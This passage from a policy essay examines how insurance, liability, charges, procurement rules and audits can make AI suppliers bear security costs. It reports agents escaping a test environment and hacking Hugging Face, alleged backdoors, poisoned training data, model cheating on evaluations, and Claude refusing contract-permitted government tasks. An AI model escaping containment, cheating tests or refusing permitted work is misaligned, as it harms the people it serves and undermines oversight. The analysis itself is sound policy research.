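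The exclusions come mostly from standard forms. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes policy wording that much of the American industry uses. In January 2026 it introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability policies, which cover injury to people, damage to property and harms such as defamation. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes all three kinds of harm when they arise from generative AI.

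It isn't clear how many customers have lost cover. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, while *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the same number as exclusions "in force". Filing gives an insurer the right to use an exclusion, but the insurer may never add it to a customer's policy. An AIG spokesman said the company adopts ISO's forms automatically. Bloomberg Law calls the rollout so far limited. But state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to Allen, so the exclusions could spread quickly when policies are renewed.

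These exclusions matter less for stolen data than for physical harm, because general liability policies usually leave data breaches to cyber insurance anyway. The CG 40 47 exclusion could apply if a tampered summary led to a patient's injury. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader clause for some specialist policies that excludes any claim arising from the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone. A firm that sells an AI assistant would have little coverage under a professional liability policy with that wording. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that exclusions would cause more disputes and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them.

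Several insurers sell explicit cover, though much of it concerns mistakes rather than break-ins.

| Seller | What it covers | Scope or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Poor model performance, false answers, bias, privacy and copyright claims | AI developers and users; up to $50 million for model errors |
| Armilla | False answers and wider AI liability | A separate AI policy with backing from the Lloyd's market |
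| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures by AI agents | A separate AI policy, linked to the company's AIUC-1 audit standard |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, disputed rights to data, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Firms that develop their own AI applications |
| Coalition | Security failures caused by AI, and fraudulent payments prompted by deepfakes | An addition to a cyber policy |
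| Cowbell | Agents that exceed their authority or expose data | Small and medium-sized American firms, from January 2027 |

The details for Cowbell come from National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. AXA XL's cover for poisoned data is unusual because it covers a weakness that originates in the model layer. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, but their study mostly measures what insurers advertise. An insurer can advertise cover for false answers and then limit it in the contract.

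Buyers have to check policies for low limits and awkward exclusions. A cyber policy with a headline limit of $5 million might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, and that could rule out almost any system built on a large language model. Insurers also differ in the assessment they require. Munich Re insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, while AIUC leaves the testing to the auditors it approves for AIUC-1.

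The largest developers need far more cover than these policies offer. Allen reports that specialist products have maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, while OpenAI has about $300 million of insurance in total. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* recounts Anthropic's warning, in its filing for a stock-market listing, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Such a promise can shift a customer's loss back to the supplier, but only if the supplier can pay.

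### Will insurers make suppliers get audited?

The hopeful argument is that insurers make money by preventing losses, so they will demand good security. LawAI, a legal research organization, points out that insurers can win customers by helping to lower premiums, and that they gain from every loss they prevent after selling a policy. Allen gives the example of fire safety, where building owners follow the rules largely because they can't get insurance otherwise. Some insurers already run tests before they sell AI cover, and this testing works as a kind of audit.

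So far, though, many insurers have found it easier to exclude AI than to assess it. Allen wants common standards and government help to change this, and argues that insurers can't reward good practice until they have a credible way to measure it. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less concerned. They expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, and they value the cyber insurance market in the United States alone at $16.6 billion. Munich Re estimated the global cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025, so the two figures must count different things.

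Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about the growth of AI insurance, but a large market doesn't guarantee careful assessment. Cyber insurance was already a multibillion-dollar business when the CrowdStrike outage caused losses that were mostly uninsured. An insurer that demands a difficult audit may lose customers to one that accepts a questionnaire. If the insurer pays for the audit, it also risks losing the customer, whose security has now improved, to a cheaper competitor at the next renewal.

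Insurers are most likely to spread cheap checks that catch common weaknesses, such as exposed keys and missing multi-factor authentication. They have less reason to pay for a deep examination of a model developer or a chip. Sharing the cost of auditing a widely used model would help, since $1,000 per firm is little to add to a $24,000 premium. But each insurer would prefer its competitors to pay.

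Car insurers solved a similar problem by jointly funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. The institute can buy a car and crash it without the manufacturer's permission. A group of AI insurers could similarly test a public model, but would need the developer's permission to examine its training data, weights or release pipeline.

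## Other ways to make suppliers bear the cost

An insurer bases the hypothetical hospital supplier's premium on the $10 million that a breach would cost the supplier, not the $500 million it would cost the 1,000 hospitals. Courts, governments and large customers can make the supplier pay for some of the hospitals' losses, and each method requires something different from an assessor.

| Instrument | Who pays | What someone has to measure | What the assessor adds | Main weakness |
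|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The supplier, after a loss | The cause and size of the loss, and sometimes the care taken | Records from before the breach | Contract limits, bankruptcy, missing proof |
| Corrective charge | The supplier, every year | Expected loss to others | An estimate of that loss | Large errors in the estimate |
| Minimum standard | The supplier, by buying the control | Whether the control is in place | A check that it is | One rule for firms with different risks |
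| Procurement rule | Any supplier that wants the contract | Compliance with the buyer's rules | A check on the supplier's word | Misses firms that don't sell to the buyer |
| Exclusion | The supplier, and customers who must replace it | Whether the supplier poses the risk the law describes | A test of the alleged risk | All or nothing, and easy to misuse |
| Required cover with a backstop | The supplier up to a limit, then others | Expected loss above the limit | A basis for a fee | Can subsidize insecurity |

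### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a victim has to show that the supplier took less than reasonable care. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would have prevented, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Without the control, the supplier would fail this test, because the control costs $2 million a year and prevents $15.3 million of expected losses. Once the supplier has the control, it owes nothing for the remaining breaches, which still cost the hospitals an average of $10 million a year.

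Under strict liability, the supplier pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. It would buy the control under either strict liability or negligence if the court gets the facts right. Strict liability has the advantage that the court doesn't need to know which precautions were available. A supplier that invents a better control, or realizes that its assistant can work with less patient data, keeps the savings. Under negligence, it has little reason to look for a safeguard that no court would blame it for lacking.

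Under strict liability, hospitals that expect full compensation may be slower to close former employees' accounts, unless courts reduce awards for a victim's carelessness. The supplier would also have to pay for damage from attacks by foreign intelligence agencies, even when it had no realistic way to stop them.

An assessor is most useful to a court in a negligence case. A report written before the breach shows, without hindsight, what the supplier knew and which warnings it ignored. But a supplier may avoid commissioning a report that could be used against it.

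### Why the bill may never reach the supplier

Software contracts often limit damages to about a year's fees. If each hospital pays $50,000 a year and can recover no more than that, a breach would cost the supplier $50 million in damages instead of $500 million. The control would then save the supplier $1.5 million a year in expected damages and $300,000 in its own losses. The total is $200,000 less than the control costs, so the supplier wouldn't buy it.

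Delta Air Lines put its losses from the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with a claim of gross negligence, which such caps often don't cover. A hospital that has no contract with the supplier may be worse off, because American courts generally reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

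Bankruptcy also limits the effect of court awards. A supplier that would lose everything it owns in a breach gains only 3% of its assets a year from the control. If the supplier is worth less than about $67 million, that gain is less than the control costs, however large the award.

Victims also have to prove who caused their loss. If criminals use a patient's Social Security number, they may have got it from the hospital, its software supplier or a shop that was breached years ago. If only one victim in ten can trace the loss to the supplier, the supplier's liability falls by 90%, about as much as under the contract limit. Signed build records and logs that the supplier can't erase would help victims trace losses, and an assessor can check in advance that both exist.

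### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

Some AI disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil calls these risks uninsurable and argues that courts should make developers pay for them when smaller accidents happen. He would hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable, require them to carry insurance, and add punitive damages when the developer responsible for an accident also risked something far worse.

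Suppose a flaw in a model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million a year, but the developer ignores it because it could never pay damages that large. The flaw also has a 1% chance each year of causing a smaller incident that does $5 million of damage. If a court added $1 billion in punitive damages for the smaller incident, the developer's expected liability would rise by $10 million a year, which equals the expected loss from the disaster.

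The developer might respond by preventing only the smaller incident, for example with a filter that blocks that particular failure but leaves the chance of a disaster unchanged. Weil therefore wants punitive damages to be largest where precautions against the smaller incident would also reduce the chance of a disaster.

The number is the weakest part of the proposal. If the chance of disaster is really 1 in 100,000, the right award is $10 billion, and no assessor can reliably tell probabilities this small apart. A rough figure may still be better than zero, which is what ordinary damages imply. The method also works only after a smaller accident has happened, and a developer facing a $1 billion penalty for one has a strong reason to hide it.

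American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in this example is 200 times the compensation. A legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

### California's suit against OpenAI

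California is trying to hold a developer responsible for risk as well as damage. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

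The complaint's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public, and that it broke California's Unfair Competition Law through unsafe testing and misleading statements about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as saying the attack was one of 80 known incidents.

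Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices challenged in the lawsuit, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the changes would include monitoring and secure test environments, and that the state seeks $2,500 per violation.

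The penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents is one violation, the total is $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But in a 1973 case about misleading sales pitches, California's highest court counted one violation for each person who received a pitch. By that count, one million misled customers would bring the total to $2.5 billion. Neither figure measures the harm that the agents did or might have done.

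OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has found. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state says it can't get the facts. The Vanguard USA reports that the state's complaint describes OpenAI's subpoena responses as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and notes that no court has tested the allegations.

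An outside assessor with continuous access could have settled some of this before anyone sued, because its records would show who knew about the flaws in the test environment and whether anyone was watching the agents. Two days after the suit, Governor Gavin Newsom released an AI regulation plan in which he called for audits that are accurate and more than "regulatory theater", in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*.

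### Charging for expected harm

A government could instead charge suppliers every year, before any breach occurs. Economists call this a corrective or Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed it in 1920. The charge equals the expected loss to others, which is the chance of a breach multiplied by the harm it would do them. The government should subtract whatever the supplier already expects to pay those victims in damages, or the supplier pays twice for the same risk.

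Nobody has to prove who caused a loss, and a supplier can't escape the charge by going bankrupt after a breach. But the assessor has to estimate the chance of a breach. To see how much an error in that estimate matters, suppose that a breach would cost others $500 million, that the chance of one is 5% with no security spending, and that each extra $1 million of spending cuts the remaining chance by about 39%. The supplier spends until another dollar would reduce the charge by less than a dollar. The table leaves out the supplier's own losses.

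| Estimated chance of a breach | Security spending | Actual chance of a breach | Spending plus others' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the true chance | $0.4 million | 4% | $20.4 million |
| Half | $3.7 million | 0.8% | $7.7 million |
| Correct | $5.1 million | 0.4% | $7.1 million |
| Double | $6.4 million | 0.2% | $7.4 million |
| Ten times | $9.7 million | 0.04% | $9.9 million |

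An estimate that is wrong by a factor of two adds less than 10% to the total cost, but one that is ten times too low nearly triples it. The charge therefore works well enough if the assessor is roughly right about ordinary breaches. It could work badly for rare disasters, where experts may disagree by a factor of ten or more.

The charge also has to fall when a supplier's security improves, or it works like the flat levy in the hospital example. If the assessor relies on an outside scan that can't detect a new control, the charge gives the supplier no reason to buy that control, even if charges are accurate on average.

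### When a minimum standard is better

A minimum standard requires every supplier to have a particular security control. The assessor only has to check that the control is in place and works, which is much easier than estimating a probability. The supplier pays for the control but not for the losses that occur despite it.

The drawback of a standard is that it applies one rule to firms with very different risks. Suppose a smaller supplier serves 50 hospitals but is otherwise the same. A breach would cost it and its customers $35 million, so the control would save them about $1 million a year but still cost $2 million a year. A standard would force the smaller supplier to waste nearly $1 million a year, whereas an accurate charge would lead only the large supplier to buy the control.

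A regulator must estimate how much harm a breach would do before deciding how strict a security standard should be. A bad estimate leads to the wrong amount of security under either a standard or a charge. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the choice between the two depends on uncertainty about firms' costs, and that uncertainty about harm alone gives no reason to prefer either. When costs are uncertain, a standard is better if slightly weaker security would lead to much greater harm, and a charge is better if harm rises gradually while the cost of preventing it rises steeply.

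AI suppliers probably need both rules and charges. Cancelling an exposed key costs almost nothing, and failing to do so can compromise thousands of firms, so a regulator can require it. It is harder to write a rule for how much a developer should spend searching for poisoned data, and a charge would leave that decision to the developer.

### How a buyer's rule acts as a price

A large buyer can set a security standard without passing a law, because a supplier that fails to meet it loses the profit on the contract. If meeting the standard costs $100,000, a firm that makes $200,000 a year in profit from government work will comply, while one that makes $30,000 will stop bidding. The penalty for failing therefore depends on how much the buyer spends, which may have little to do with how much harm the supplier could cause.

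The American government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a history of the government's cybersecurity rules for suppliers. Firms often extend the practices they adopt for government work to their commercial business, so other customers may benefit too.

The Pentagon at first let suppliers vouch for their own security. In 2019 an audit of nine contractors found that they weren't meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. The Pentagon then introduced three levels of confidence. A self-assessment gave the lowest level, a review of the supplier's plans and an interview gave the middle one, and an on-site inspection gave the highest.

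The Pentagon also proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which most suppliers would have needed an outside assessment before they could win a contract. Suppliers and agencies objected to the burden, and the Pentagon cut the number of suppliers that would need an outside assessment from 221,286 to 78,085. Schoemaker cites estimates of $14,300 a year for a self-assessment and $37,000 for an outside assessment and certificate. Neither figure includes the cost of the security controls. The Pentagon began phasing CMMC into contracts in November 2025.

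This history shows that a purchasing rule without an outside check gives suppliers little incentive to improve their security, because they can keep the contract by lying about it. Prosecution for fraud makes lying riskier. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity to federal customers. The history doesn't show that certified contractors had fewer breaches, which is what a buyer most needs to know.

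Outside checks also cost small firms more relative to their size. An extra $22,700 a year for certification is trivial for Microsoft, but it could wipe out the profit of a small company with a useful security tool. Schoemaker recommends reserving audits for riskier systems and leaving the final decision to the government, even when outside auditors do the work.

### The federal exclusion of Anthropic

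A buyer can also ban a supplier and forbid its own contractors to use the supplier's products. In 2026 the Pentagon did this to Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk, though no breach had prompted the decision. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

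The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, a malicious unwanted function, or other subversion | Sabotage, a malicious unwanted function, data theft, or other manipulation |
| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | The same |
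| Main safeguard | An explanation to Congress | A hearing for the supplier, which can wait if the need is urgent |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

The evidence was thin, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the model could contain backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

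Anthropic replied that it can't access, change or shut down its models once they are on the Pentagon's systems, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a risk and that the Pentagon had shown no sign of considering milder measures.

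The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and more than once those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas military operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

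The majority read "manipulate" to include openly building restrictions into a product, whatever the motive. It also accepted that a "clean break" was better than a slow review of each use of Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The same article warns that this reading of "manipulate" could cover any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

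On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full appeals court (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

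Contractors still have to follow the surviving ban, although Lin has permanently blocked the other designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. The ban applies to work for the Pentagon, not for the whole federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### What an independent assessment would have changed

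An assessor could have checked the most serious allegation, that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, by examining the network connections and access rights on the Pentagon's systems. Lin found that the risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. An outside report would have made the allegation hard to include in the memorandum.

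An assessor could also have tested how often Claude refused tasks that the contract allowed, and compared its refusal rate with those of rival models. The refusals at one health agency came from the ordinary commercial version, not the version for national security users. Testing each new model before use could have served as the less intrusive measure that both laws refer to. But a model might pass every test and still refuse in a rare situation, just as poisoned data can stay hidden until its trigger appears.

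More testing might not have changed the outcome, though. The Pentagon had already cleared Anthropic for secret work after 18 months of vetting, and the department and its cloud providers tested each model before use. The memorandum discussed none of this. Neither law requires the decision-maker to get an assessment from outside the government. No assessor could have settled the real disagreement, which was whether a company may limit how the military uses its product.

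Exclusion is a crude price because the supplier loses all of its sales to the buyer, whether the expected harm is $1 million or $1 billion, and improving security doesn't win any of them back unless the buyer lifts the ban. Exclusion makes sense when a supplier is working for a hostile government and no charge would make its product acceptable. For ordinary weaknesses, a buyer can demand a fix and a second assessment.

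### Nuclear and terrorism backstops

When losses could exceed what a supplier can pay, a government can require it to carry insurance and arrange for others to pay above a limit. The United States has done this for nuclear accidents since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor site must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, although Congress has promised to consider what to do about any further losses.

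Because of the shared layer, an accident at one nuclear plant costs every operator money, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and compare their performance. Leading AI developers could join a similar pool, which would pay for a loss too large for any one of them to cover and give each a reason to want the others audited.

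The nuclear scheme would also work badly for the AI supply chain because the operator's cover protects the companies that supply the reactor. Victims have only one firm to pursue, which removes most of the problem of proof but leaves the suppliers with little to lose. If model developers took on all the liability for AI, they would pay for a compromised gateway they had no control over, and its maintainer would pay nothing.

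The scheme for terrorism shares losses between insurers and taxpayers. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer the cover. After an attack that the government certifies, each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of those premiums and $700 million of losses would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

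The government charges nothing for this promise in advance. It can later recover some of what it pays out through a surcharge on commercial policyholders, but careful firms pay the surcharge at the same rate as careless ones. In the programme's first two decades the government never certified an attack, so nobody has seen how the programme works when it has to pay claims.

A free backstop for AI could encourage firms to depend on the same component. In the earlier example, 100 firms each paid $24,000 for cover if their losses were independent, and $118,000 if they all relied on one gateway. If the government promised to pay all losses above a combined $20 million, the premium with one gateway would fall to $23,600, slightly less than the independent firms paid. The insurer would have no reason to ask which gateway its customers use, and taxpayers would take on an expected loss of $1.6 million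 a year. If the government charged for that expected loss, each firm would pay $39,600 and would again save money by choosing a different gateway.

Cristian Trout has proposed AI schemes along both lines. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the nuclear scheme and argues for strict but limited liability for developers, with compulsory insurance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government cover the losses that nobody else could, and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Experts, including the developers, would estimate that risk under a scoring method that rewards honest answers.

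Without the fee, Trout's second scheme would be a subsidy. Like a corrective charge, the fee depends on an estimate of the expected loss, and an estimate ten times too low would leave taxpayers covering 90% of that loss. The government can reduce the damage from a bad estimate by making cover conditional on an outside assessment and by leaving the developer to pay a meaningful share of every loss. But politicians will face pressure to keep the fee low, since developers know exactly what they pay and taxpayers won't notice the subsidy until something goes wrong.

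## Who pays the assessor, and how that affects the findings

Suppose an assessor makes $200,000 a year in profit from auditing the firm that sells the hospital's assistant, and expects to keep the work for five more years. The assessor finds a serious weakness. Reporting it would raise the chance of losing the client by 60 percentage points, an expected cost of $600,000. Leaving it out carries a 5% chance of being found out, which would cost the assessor $5 million in legal bills and the loss of its licence and clients. The expected penalty is only $250,000, so the assessor can expect to make more money by leaving the weakness out.

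In general, an assessor gains by shading its findings when

B > p × F

where B is the business it expects to lose by reporting honestly, p is the chance that someone catches it shading, and F is the penalty if they do. Many assessors will report honestly even when shading would pay, but they will tend to lose work to those who don't.

Every reform proposed for AI assessment changes at least one of these terms. B falls if a public body chooses the assessor, if the fee comes from a common pool, or if the assessor can keep a client for only a few years. Random repeat checks raise p, as does a right to publish, which lets outsiders look for mistakes. Legal liability and the threat of losing a licence raise F. In the example, honesty would become more profitable if p rose above 12% or F rose above $12 million.

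### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these reforms comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court began requiring many heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

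Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants, they randomly placed 233 in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
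- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants in the old system, which made it possible to compare the two.

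| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of soot and dust that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of soot and dust that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the old system, auditors reported 93% of the soot and dust readings as legal, but 59% of the repeat readings were over the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. This can't be because better auditors chose to join the new system, since some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more violations in the new one.

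Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it falls by almost half if the top 1% of readings are capped. Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator punishes plants. The regulator issued a closure warning or ordered the plant's power cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was slightly over.

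Their tentative estimate is that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

### What the experiment leaves open

Because the new system came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Still, reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after a recent repeat check. But the experiment didn't randomize either change separately, so other explanations are possible.

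The parts probably depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, paying from a pool doesn't stop them from looking for a lenient one. Without repeat checks, a randomly assigned auditor can still collect the fee and invent the readings. The old system already had rotation and a severe penalty on paper, but almost nobody checked the auditors' work, so p was close to zero and a large F made little difference.

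Repeat checks are harder for AI than for chimneys, where a second team can use the same kind of instrument ten days later and expect a similar reading. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how it scored cheating, so two honest teams could easily disagree. If an authority punished every large disagreement, it would punish honest assessors too. Repeat checks are easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the first team tested. Simple facts are also easy to check again, such as whether a leaked key still works or whether the security team approved a model before release.

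Repeat checks are also less likely to reach an auditor who does few audits. If each report has a 20% chance of a repeat check, an auditor who slants ten reports has an 89% chance that at least one of them will be checked. An AI assessor who completes only three audits a year has a 49% chance, even if all three are slanted. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, but Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff the strongest AI audit regimes lawmakers have proposed.

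### How credit ratings failed

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the 1970s the main agencies began charging the borrowers and banks that issued the debt. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid agencies to rate them. If an agency refused to give a security the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to another agency. A handful of banks arranged much of this business, so an agency that offended one of them could lose many future deals.

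The official US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. One cause was that the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to conflicts of interest as another. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business, and that the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

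Competition between raters doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In 2011 Becker and Milbourn found that where Fitch, the third-largest credit rating agency, gained market share in corporate bonds, its two larger rivals gave more generous ratings that predicted defaults less well. Bae, Kang and Wang disputed this in 2015, arguing that differences between industries explained the generous ratings.

Competition may help more when the new rater has a different kind of customer. In 2014 Xia found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies. For AI suppliers, this suggests that a rater paid by hospitals could be a useful check on one paid by vendors, although it would need access to more than an outside scan can detect.

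### Freedman and Scholl on a market for assessors

Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license independent verification organizations (IVOs) for AI. Fathom sponsored SB 813, the California law that sets up such a scheme (Fathom, 2026). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which a government says what outcomes it wants and licensed IVOs compete to check whether AI systems achieve them. Developers volunteer for the checks in return for a trusted credential and more legal certainty.

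Hadfield and Freedman make the fullest case for competing IVOs in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to keep up with AI, while companies have no democratic authority to decide what risks the public should bear. IVOs would supply the expertise, and the government would keep the power to set goals and revoke licences. The IVOs, rather than the developers, would design and run the tests. Courts, insurers and large customers could give developers reasons to take part.

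In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a reply to an article by Freedman, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl expects the independent verification organizations (IVOs) to apply the weakest rules the government allows and compete on speed and cost. He points out that the credit-rating agencies had government approval too. They would have lost market share immediately by being strict, while the penalty for being lenient was perhaps a decade away. Such a delay makes a penalty much weaker, because at an interest rate of 10% a year, a $5 million penalty in ten years is worth only about $1.9 million today.

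Scholl also doubts that customers would insist on strict assessors. Someone buying a building wants good fire safety because they could lose the building. An AI customer might be happy with a lenient IVO, or even prefer one, because other people would bear much of the harm. Better information for buyers wouldn't remove this security externality.

Freedman's best reply is that an IVO that goes easy on one developer could lose its licence, and therefore all its business, if the government finds out. The government can also revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods have become obsolete, without waiting for a disaster. A single public testing agency might be more independent, but it could fall behind the technology, and there would be no competing results to compare with its own.

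Scholl could answer that the threat of losing a licence works only if the government can recognize bad work and is willing to act on it. Gujarat's regulator could strike off auditors, yet they still falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. If only three IVOs can assess an advanced model, the government may hesitate to close one. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He also reports that the accountants for FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined just $745,000. A fine of that size would do little to deter an assessor that stood to lose more in fees, even if the assessor were certain to be caught.

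The evidence favours Scholl on this point, at least where developers choose and pay their own assessors. But he goes too far in saying that random assignment would destroy the incentive to compete. Gujarat's auditors couldn't choose their plants, yet they earned more for being accurate. A public body could similarly give more work to IVOs with better records, which would make them compete on accuracy rather than on pleasing developers.

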